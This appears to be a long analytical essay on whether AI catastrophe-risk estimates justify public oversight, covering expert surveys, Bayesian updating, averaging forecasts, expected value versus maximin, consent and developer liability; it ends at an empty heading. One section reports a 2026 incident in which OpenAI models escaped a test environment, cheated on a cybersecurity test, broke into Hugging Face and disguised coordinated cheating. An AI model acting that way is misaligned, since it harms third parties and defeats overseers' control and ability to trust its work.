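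Expectations of AI's impact have risen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 people rated the likely importance of AI by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale where electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts thought that if nobody took further precautions, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Their highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons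 design.

| Who answered | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
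| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% |

The larger percentages are mostly for smaller harms. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. At $10 million per life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold, so the 21.5% covers harms too different in size to multiply by a single figure. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

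The smaller harms also contribute much less to the total expected harm. Fifty deaths are valued at $500 million, so a 62% chance of an event that just met that threshold has an expected harm of $310 million. If a tenth of Americans died, the loss would be $340 trillion, and a 2% chance of that has an expected harm of $6.8 trillion. The argument for oversight therefore depends mainly on the probabilities that are hardest to check.

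Other recent figures add little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 percentage points of which came from AI, according to a revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the question Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. The models were trained on human writing, including these surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement with the human estimates does not independently support those estimates.

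### Breaking the disaster into steps

A forecaster can also divide a catastrophe into stages and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that developers build AI that can outperform people at most work, a 25% chance that such a system then pursues goals its developers did not intend, and a 10% chance that they fail to stop it before the damage is permanent. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 2%.

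This method shows where two people disagree, but small differences at each stage compound. Someone who halved each of the three numbers would get 0.25%, an eighth of the first answer. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster, leaving out, for example, an engineered pandemic that people start with the help of AI. The later stages concern systems that do not exist yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the estimate would reflect present technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

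### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal testing environment, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. The damage seems to have been limited. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

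Researchers had warned of incidents like this for years, and officials had often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Officials can no longer reasonably do so. The incident is direct evidence that a system can pursue its task by means its developer never authorized, and that containment can fail. It is much weaker evidence about the last of the three stages, because the models did not gain lasting control of anything.

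Ajeya Cotra took part in an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she emphasizes that over a thousand AI agents, which were supposed to work separately, cooperated on elaborate ways to cheat and tried to disguise what they were doing. Measured from the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her judgment deserves weight because she examined the evidence and had expected something milder. But she was judging how far the agents' behavior had developed, and the rest of the way to a takeover could be much harder.

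Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames OpenAI instead. She argues that the company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and then described the failure in a way that advertised the power of its models. She proposes compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment and liability for harm to third parties. Her reading supports the fourth premise of the argument for external oversight, that developers take too little care, more than it supports the second. The two readings are compatible, since careless containment is one way a dangerous system could escape.

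Bayes' rule shows how much an incident should change an estimate. The odds of catastrophe after the incident equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of how likely the incident was if AI is heading for catastrophe to how likely it was if AI is not. If the ratio is 3, an estimate of 0.4% rises to about 1.2%, and one of 3% rises to about 8.5%. If sloppy testing would have produced the incident either way, the ratio is 1 and neither estimate should change. People who predicted such an incident whatever the long-run danger should therefore change their minds least. The pessimist's odds also remain the same multiple of the optimist's, unless the two disagree about the ratio.

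Analysts cannot estimate how often incidents happen from a single case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and open the worst to independent investigation. Analysts would need a count of incidents and also the number of times agents could have misbehaved but did not. With both numbers, they could estimate the risk of smaller accidents fairly well, and at least see whether the early stages of a larger one were becoming more common.

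### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic and conclude that none of them works for this risk.

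Most estimates of risk come from a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and changing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by 20%. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. People propose substitutes such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence about whether developers will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

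A well-tested theory can help estimate the likelihood of an event that has no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to do that much damage. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no well-tested theory of either.

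Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's track record is no help in judging forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet only 1% of the events in the example are rare enough for the two to differ, and on those the expected difference in score, under a common scoring rule, is only around 0.01. The average difference across all events is thus around 0.0001, and each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before it could be told apart from luck.

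The figure is so high because the two forecasters in the example predict different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Asking only about rare events would reveal the bias with even fewer. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none occurred, the forecasts would look too high, because if each true chance were 1%, that result would occur only about 5% of the time. So forecasters' tendency to exaggerate rare dangers can be measured. But Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection still applies, since accuracy about 300 other dangers might not carry over to AI.

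Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Unfamiliarity with AI safety could also make estimates too low. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

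The usual reply is that a decision about whether to regulate implies a probability even if nobody estimates one. Suppose that a rule costing $10 billion would halve the chance of a $10 trillion harm. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance reduces the expected loss by 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is therefore acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

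The reply is correct about what the decision implies, but it doesn't make the surveys more accurate. How much their inaccuracy matters depends on what the rule costs. The medians of superforecasters and AI experts, 0.38% and 3%, are both above the 0.2% threshold, so the two groups could agree on this rule while disagreeing about the risk. If the rule cost $50 billion, the chance would have to exceed 1%, and the decision would depend on which group the government believed. Some estimates are far outside this range. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes a figure below 0.01% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and figures of about 10–25% to heads of leading AI companies.

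Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. A reader who commented on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a sound policy should also work if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason not to base a burdensome restriction on a survey median, but it gives no reason to treat the probability as zero. Some decision rules do not need a precise probability.

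Even if the forecasts were accurate, readers could not tell whether most of them give the risk with or without a rule, because they do not specify which precautions they assume. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to bring about protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low figures already assume some oversight, so using them as the risk without oversight would understate the value of oversight.

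### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose a government gives equal weight to an optimist who puts the risk at 0.4% and a pessimist who puts it at 3%. The average is 1.7%, which is more than four times the optimist's figure and over half the pessimist's. For a harm of $10 trillion, the optimist expects a loss of $40 billion, the pessimist $300 billion, and the government $170 billion.

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a minority of very high answers also pulled the mean up to 16.2%, while the median was 5%. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the expected harm calculated from the same answers.

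Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, and they usually apply it to odds rather than probabilities. For 0.4% and 3% it gives about 1.1%. The choice of average matters more when the estimates are further apart. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* gives the concerned group's estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and the skeptics' as 0.12%. The simple average of those two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. In a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in such forecasts, its author defended the geometric mean as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple average.

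The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If two forecasters share a view of the world but have made different errors in judging the same evidence, a geometric mean is a sensible way to cancel out the errors. If each has a different model and the government thinks the two models are equally likely to be right, the laws of probability require the ordinary average. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many disagreements in the follow-up to the tournament came from fundamental differences in worldview, so the second case fits better.

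Weighting the estimates equally is still a choice, and giving the pessimist a weight of 10% instead lowers the average of 0.4% and 3% from 1.7% to 0.66%. An ordinary average is also easy to distort, because a person who is certain of doom adds almost a full percentage point even with a weight of 1%. The tournament gives some support for using medians, which were considerably more accurate than individual forecasters on the questions with known answers. But those questions were short-term, and a median discards the extreme possibilities that matter most to an expected-value calculation.

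Averaging estimates of the risk and then applying a single estimate of the remedy's effect can also give a badly wrong answer, because people who disagree about the danger often disagree about the remedy. Suppose the optimist thinks an inspection law would halve the 0.4% risk, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. The pessimist thinks the problem is much harder and that the law would remove only a twentieth of the 3% risk, or 0.15 points. The average reduction is 0.175 points. A government that took the average risk of 1.7% and accepted the optimist's view of the law would instead expect a reduction of 0.85 points, which is nearly five times as much and far more than either adviser expects.

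### Separating the writing of scenarios from the pricing

Asking about specific disasters, rather than the overall chance of doom, might produce better estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and a second group, of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise as they learned more. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal program had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner and wind direction.

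Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model. Disasters arrive at random, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the average number of disasters in a year multiplied by the average loss. To use the model, an analyst has to know what kinds of disaster to include. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves disasters out of the last group, so that underwriters can put figures on them.

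Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an estimate based only on past events. Suppose that AI incidents have so far happened twice a year and cost $10 million each, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. If the scenario writers then describe a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, it adds $100 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $120 million. The estimate from history alone would have been a sixth of that. Carpenter and colleagues find that the combined process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios.

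Under this model, the writers and the underwriters should also be independent. Someone who has just invented a vivid disaster is liable to find it plausible, and details that make a story more convincing also make it less probable. A separate underwriter can lower the estimate, so the process could reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several kinds of risk in parallel and writing scenarios with enough detail about causes to show where a precaution would have stopped the disaster. The detail about causes is the most useful suggestion for judging oversight, because an underwriter could estimate the risk from the same scenario with and without a rule.

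The underwriters' 1-in-1,000 estimate would still be a judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor could object to it as they do to the others, but it would concern a specific chain of events, parts of which people could test. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate would leave out disasters nobody has imagined. Underwriters also learn from claims, so they could not learn from an extinction, because no claims would follow it.

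## Whether expected value is the right rule for rare disasters

The argument's third premise is that policy should be guided by expected harm, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the harm. Even a government that trusted its estimate of that chance would need a reason to use this rule instead of preparing for the worst case or the most likely one.

One reason to use expected value is consistency. A government that spends $2 million per expected life saved on roads, while refusing to spend $1 million per life in hospitals, could save more people by moving the money. Expected value also gives every death the same weight, whether people die one at a time or all at once. And it leads to good results over many decisions, because good and bad luck average out. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a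 sure $4. A cautious person might reasonably take the $4 once. But over 1,000 rounds the flips will almost certainly pay close to $5,000, against $4,000 for the safe choice, so nearly everyone should prefer the flips.

Regulators make thousands of decisions about crash barriers and medicines, so their good and bad luck roughly cancels. This averaging argument gives little support to using expected value for extinction, which can happen only once and which no later success would make up for. The other two reasons for using expected value still apply. Expected value treats a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people as equal to the certain death of 80 million, but a reasonable person might think either one worse.

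### Pascal's mugging

Critics also object that expected-value reasoning is fanatical, meaning that even a minute probability can decide what to do if the stakes are large enough. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it first appeared in a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

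In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over a wallet containing 10 livres in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal sees perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, and a much smaller chance of getting 20,000. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

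Pascal's mistake was arguably to fix a probability before hearing the offer. His first answer was better, because he lowered the probability as the promised reward grew. A limit on how much any outcome can be worth would also have protected him. The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from plausible claims about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

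The usual estimates of AI risk are far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. Using Toby Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans have on average about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's figure for AI alone, 10% over a century, is about 0.6% per decade on the same assumptions. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, or half the risk from cars. These estimates may be wrong, but regulators routinely deal with risks of this size.

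At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 340 million Americans now alive amounts to 0.34 expected deaths and would justify spending $3.4 million. If the same chance applied to 10 trillion future people, it would amount to 10,000 expected deaths and justify $100 billion. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, so the $100 billion depends almost entirely on how many future people the analyst assumes. Counting only living people limits the stakes. If oversight cost $5 billion and the harm was the death of every American, oversight would have to lower the risk by about 1.5 in a million to break even, whatever the analyst assumed about future people.

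The charge of fanaticism can still apply to a particular rule, which might lower a 1% risk by only one in a billion. An EA Forum post compares working on such risks to voting, which people consider sensible even though one vote rarely decides an election. That is a fair defense of an individual's small contribution, but a national government has far more influence than one voter and should expect its rules to have a larger effect.

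Opponents of oversight can make the same mistake with benefits. They could claim that AI might give 10 trillion people wonderful lives, and that a safety rule has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing this. The $100 billion would then count against the rule. Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* describes the cost of strangling AI as "incalculable", and an incalculable cost would outweigh the benefits of any precaution. A government that ignores tiny chances of disaster should treat tiny chances of enormous benefits the same way.

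### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Economists distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% as the chance of horrific harm within 50 years. Regulators can sometimes decide without such probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it wherever in that range the benefits fall.

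When the range is too wide for that, some philosophers recommend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the probabilities would be wise to choose B.

John Rawls thought the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, suited situations with three features: nobody can estimate the probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in disaster. AI may have the first and third features, but it lacks the second, since people care a great deal about the cures and income it might bring. Sunstein adds that a society following the rule could face many possible catastrophes of unknown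 probability, spend everything on preventing the first few, and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible danger with a 90% chance of occurring.

Economists often object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein disagrees, because people who don't know the probabilities can't be weighing them against gains. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If the worst case is much worse and the loss is modest, he says they should take strong precautions, and "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it".

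Sunstein had earlier called this approach the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. In the paper of that name, Sunstein (2006) based it partly on uncertainty, but also on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and on politicians' habit of delaying when costs come now and benefits much later. The principle is therefore partly a correction for people who apply expected value badly. For AI, it would readily support incident reports and independent testing, which cost little compared with a catastrophe, but it would support a ban much less strongly, because a ban would give up most of AI's benefits. Past uses of maximin are also a reason for care. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

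### The dismal theorem

Expected value can appear to justify unlimited precaution. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how this can happen when scientists are unsure of a system's basic features. If they do not know how variable it is, they have to average their forecasts over every plausible degree of variability, including some that make extreme outcomes fairly common. The averaged forecast has a fat tail, meaning the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows.

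The expected loss can be infinite if the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size grows. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1-in-100 chance, one costing $2 trillion a 1-in-200 chance, one costing $4 trillion a 1-in-400 chance, and so on. Each adds $10 billion to the expected loss, and because the list never ends, the total is infinite. If each doubling of the loss cut the probability to a quarter instead of a half, the terms would be $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and the total would be only $20 billion. Weitzman showed, in what he called the dismal theorem, that under certain assumptions the probability of extreme losses falls slowly enough (the tail is "fat" enough) to make the expected loss infinite.

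Nordhaus (2010), a paper by the climate economist William Nordhaus, points out that the infinite result requires possible losses with no upper bound as well as a fat tail. Losses from AI do have an upper bound if only living people count. If the loss were capped at $3.4 quadrillion, the value of all American lives, the list in the example would stop after twelve entries, at a total of $120 billion. The tail would still matter, because half of that total comes from disasters with a combined chance of about 1 in 3,000, and a short record of incidents would probably contain none of them.

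Whether a real tail is fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply is partly an empirical question. *Testing the dismal theorem* applies a statistical test to estimates of the harm from carbon emissions. Results from two of three climate-economy models did not support the theorem, but those from the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the future.

An infinite expected loss would also be a poor argument for any particular rule. If the loss were infinite both with and without the rule, the difference would be undefined. The theorem better supports measures that limit how bad a disaster can get, such as a reliable way to shut a model down.

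### Aversion to risk

Buchak's alternative keeps the probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. For a choice with a bad outcome worth u₁ and a better one worth u₂, which has probability p, the value is

u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁).

If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p² instead. In Buchak's example, a student has a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which would be worth 10, and a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which would be worth 1. Failure is worth nothing. Music has the higher expected value, at 1 compared with 0.99 for law, but when the probabilities are squared, law scores 0.98 and music 0.1.

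Squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles the weight given to a small risk of catastrophe. A 99% chance of survival counts as 0.99², or 98.01%, so the 1% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of 1.99%. This cuts the risk reduction needed to break even by about half. Oversight that costs $5 billion and guards against a $10 trillion harm would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 4,000, instead of 1 in 2,000.

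Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are. But she thinks someone choosing for others whose attitudes are unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She concludes that governments should accept very burdensome limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. The same reasoning would support strict oversight of AI, which also lowers the chance of a disaster but would be a needless burden if none was coming.

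Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers Buchak's principle too strong because it would rule out a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse it. He would give cautious people extra weight but not a veto, and notes that governments may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

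Pettigrew also shows that caution can lead to a very strange preference for hastening human extinction. He imagines a moderately cautious person, who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new bird species than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If this person also holds longtermist values, and considers a billion years of misery as bad as a billion years of happiness is good, they should prefer to hasten extinction because it would prevent the misery. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the values behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the future dangers directly.

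So risk aversion favors oversight only if oversight makes the worst outcome less likely. For those who count only people now alive, that outcome is probably extinction. But for someone who most fears permanent tyranny, oversight that gave a government control over the most powerful AI could be the greater danger.

### Four rules applied to the same choice

Minimax regret, another rule that uses no probabilities, is to choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and the best that any available policy would have achieved in the same circumstances.

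In the table, safe AI is worth 100 units, a disaster is worth −900, and oversight always costs 15.

| Policy | AI is safe anyway (98%) | Disaster that oversight would prevent (1%) | Disaster that oversight would not prevent (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 85 | 85 | −915 |
| No oversight | 100 | −900 | −900 |

Having no oversight gives the higher expected value, 80 units to 75. Oversight reduces the chance of losing 1,000 units by one percentage point, which is worth 10 units, but it also lowers the total by 15 units. Under Buchak's formula with squared probabilities, the same reduction in risk is worth 19.7 units, so oversight has the higher value, 65.1 to 60.4.

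Maximin favors no oversight because the worst case without oversight (−900) is better than the worst case with it (−915). This is an odd result for a rule known for its caution. It arises because oversight would not prevent every disaster, and maximin does not count a lower probability of disaster as a benefit. Sunstein would not follow maximin here, since the two worst cases are almost equally bad.

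Minimax regret favors oversight. A government that adopts oversight could regret losing at most 15 units, while a government without it could regret losing 985, the difference between 85 and −900 in the middle column.

The rules give different answers partly because the table deducts so much for oversight. If it deducted 5 units instead of 15, oversight would be the better choice under expected value too. It would still be the worse choice under maximin, however small the deduction, as long as some disaster remained that oversight could not prevent.

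Minimax regret would favor oversight in this table even if the preventable disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance. Adding an equally unlikely state in which oversight blocked a benefit of 2,000 units would reverse the result. Both rules that ignore probabilities are therefore more vulnerable to a mugger than expected value is, since a mugger only has to get a scenario considered. Gardiner tries to prevent this by admitting only realistic threats, but as Sunstein observes, calling an outcome unrealistic requires some judgment about its probability.

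### Certain benefits and speculative risks

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2022) treats the uncertainty as a reason to wait and calls the case against regulating AI for existential risk overwhelming. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether an existential risk exists. He also argues that regulators could not tell which research was dangerous, that national rules could strengthen rogue states, and that nobody could verify whether other countries were obeying an international ban. He would instead subsidize the development of AI that poses no such threat, which he thinks would also build knowledge of the dangers.

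The comparison between certain benefits and uncertain risks is misleading. A safety rule would not remove all the benefits of AI, so only the benefits it would delay or prevent count against it, and those are uncertain too. McGinnis's claim that the risks are not imminent has also become harder to defend since 2022, particularly after the Hugging Face breach. His doubts about what regulators can detect and verify are more serious, but they concern how well oversight would work and would apply even if everyone agreed about the danger.

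In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use international law to answer McGinnis. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Asbestos shows the danger of waiting for certainty. By the time scientists had established that it caused lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. In the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, small island states also argued against waiting for conclusive evidence. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," Vanuatu's ambassador said.

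Courts have given this principle some legal force. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states' duty of care over seabed mining applies when the evidence is insufficient but there are plausible signs of danger. It took a similar view of greenhouse gases in 2024. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to regulate the existential risk from AI. They would require developers to fully understand a product's potential harms before selling it.

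The law seems to give firmer support to a right to act before there is proof than to a duty to do so. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 considered the precautionary principle's general legal status unsettled, and a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as shifting the burden of proof. The principle also leaves open how much safety to require. As they explain, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, whereas cost-benefit analysis also considers whether the goal is worth its cost.

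Requiring developers to prove that their products are safe is also hard to apply consistently, because a regulator held to the same standard could not prove its own rule harmless and so could not adopt it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest form of precaution "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

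A government can also act in stages. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, that could mean collecting incident reports and training government evaluators now, while leaving stricter controls for later. *Radical Optionality* proposes a similar middle course between leaving AI alone and restricting it in advance. These measures would help regulators learn more before they act, as McGinnis wants.

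### Consent

Adding up harms and benefits can also hide who is harmed and who benefits. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 1,000 people in a town but would save 20 lives elsewhere. It causes 10 expected deaths and prevents 20, so it passes an expected-value test. The townspeople could still object that nobody asked them. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even after correctly calculating that an operation is clearly worth the risk.

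Pettigrew describes a similar problem among eight climbers roped together. Their leader must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent, and if she falls, everyone falls. All eight agree on the odds and on how much the summit is worth, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. She knows what the others would prefer, and only the changing weather stops her from consulting them first. AI developers have more time to consult, and they put billions of people at risk.

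If a company's decision might kill people who have no part in it, those people have a claim to help decide whether it goes ahead and on what terms. They cannot each have a veto, since a single refusal could then stop driving or the building of power stations, but they can have a collective say through elections, legislatures and public agencies. This argument for public oversight does not require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe or a price for a life.

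The argument from consent requires more than an outside check, because an auditor hired by the developer might lower the risk considerably without giving the public any say. People cannot consent to a danger that a company keeps secret, so developers would have to disclose what they know, and a public body would need the power to refuse. The rules would not necessarily be strict, since voters might knowingly accept a 1% risk for the sake of new medicines. Patients waiting for those medicines have as much right to be heard as people who fear a disaster.

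National oversight can only partly meet this claim. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and most other people have no vote over the companies that build frontier AI. An American regulator would give some of the people at risk a say, while the rest would depend on their own governments' laws and on international agreements.

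## Why developers' own incentives may leave too much risk

The argument's fourth premise is that developers would bear too little of the harm to take enough care on their own. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it an externality. A factory that empties waste into a river pays for its workers and fuel but not for the fish its waste kills, so it pollutes more than it would if it owned the fishery.

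A risk can be an externality too. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 trillion. The company cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. A safety measure that costs $20 billion and halves the risk would save society $500 billion in expectation but save the company only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about its own money would decline it.

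The company in this example weighs the risk carefully and correctly, yet it would buy the measure only if it cost less than $5 billion, while society would gain from it at any price below $500 billion. That 100-to-1 ratio is the size of the harm divided by the company's value, so the gap is widest for the largest disasters. It disappears for a $1 billion incident, the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, as long as a court makes the company pay.

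### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call people and companies "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid an accident costing $100,000 as one costing $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

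The size of the problem depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing if it took proper care. Suppose the measure in the example cost $8 billion instead of $20 billion. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $5 billion, so the company would decline it. But if courts treated the measure as proper care under a negligence rule, adopting it would remove all $10 billion of the company's expected liability, so the company would pay the $8 billion. A negligence rule thus raises the most the company would spend from $5 billion to $10 billion, which is still far below $500 billion. The rule also requires judges to know what proper care means for a technology whose developers are still working that out.

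Judgment-proof companies may also choose the wrong precautions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that they may prefer measures that reduce the likelihood of accidents over ones that reduce the harm. In the example, a shutdown system that reduced the harm from $100 trillion to $50 trillion would be worth $500 billion to society but nothing to the company, which would lose its $1 trillion in an accident either way.

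Companies are unlikely to fill the gap by buying insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. For the company in the example, the share is 99%. A fair premium for full coverage would be 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, which is everything the company owns.

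### Races between developers

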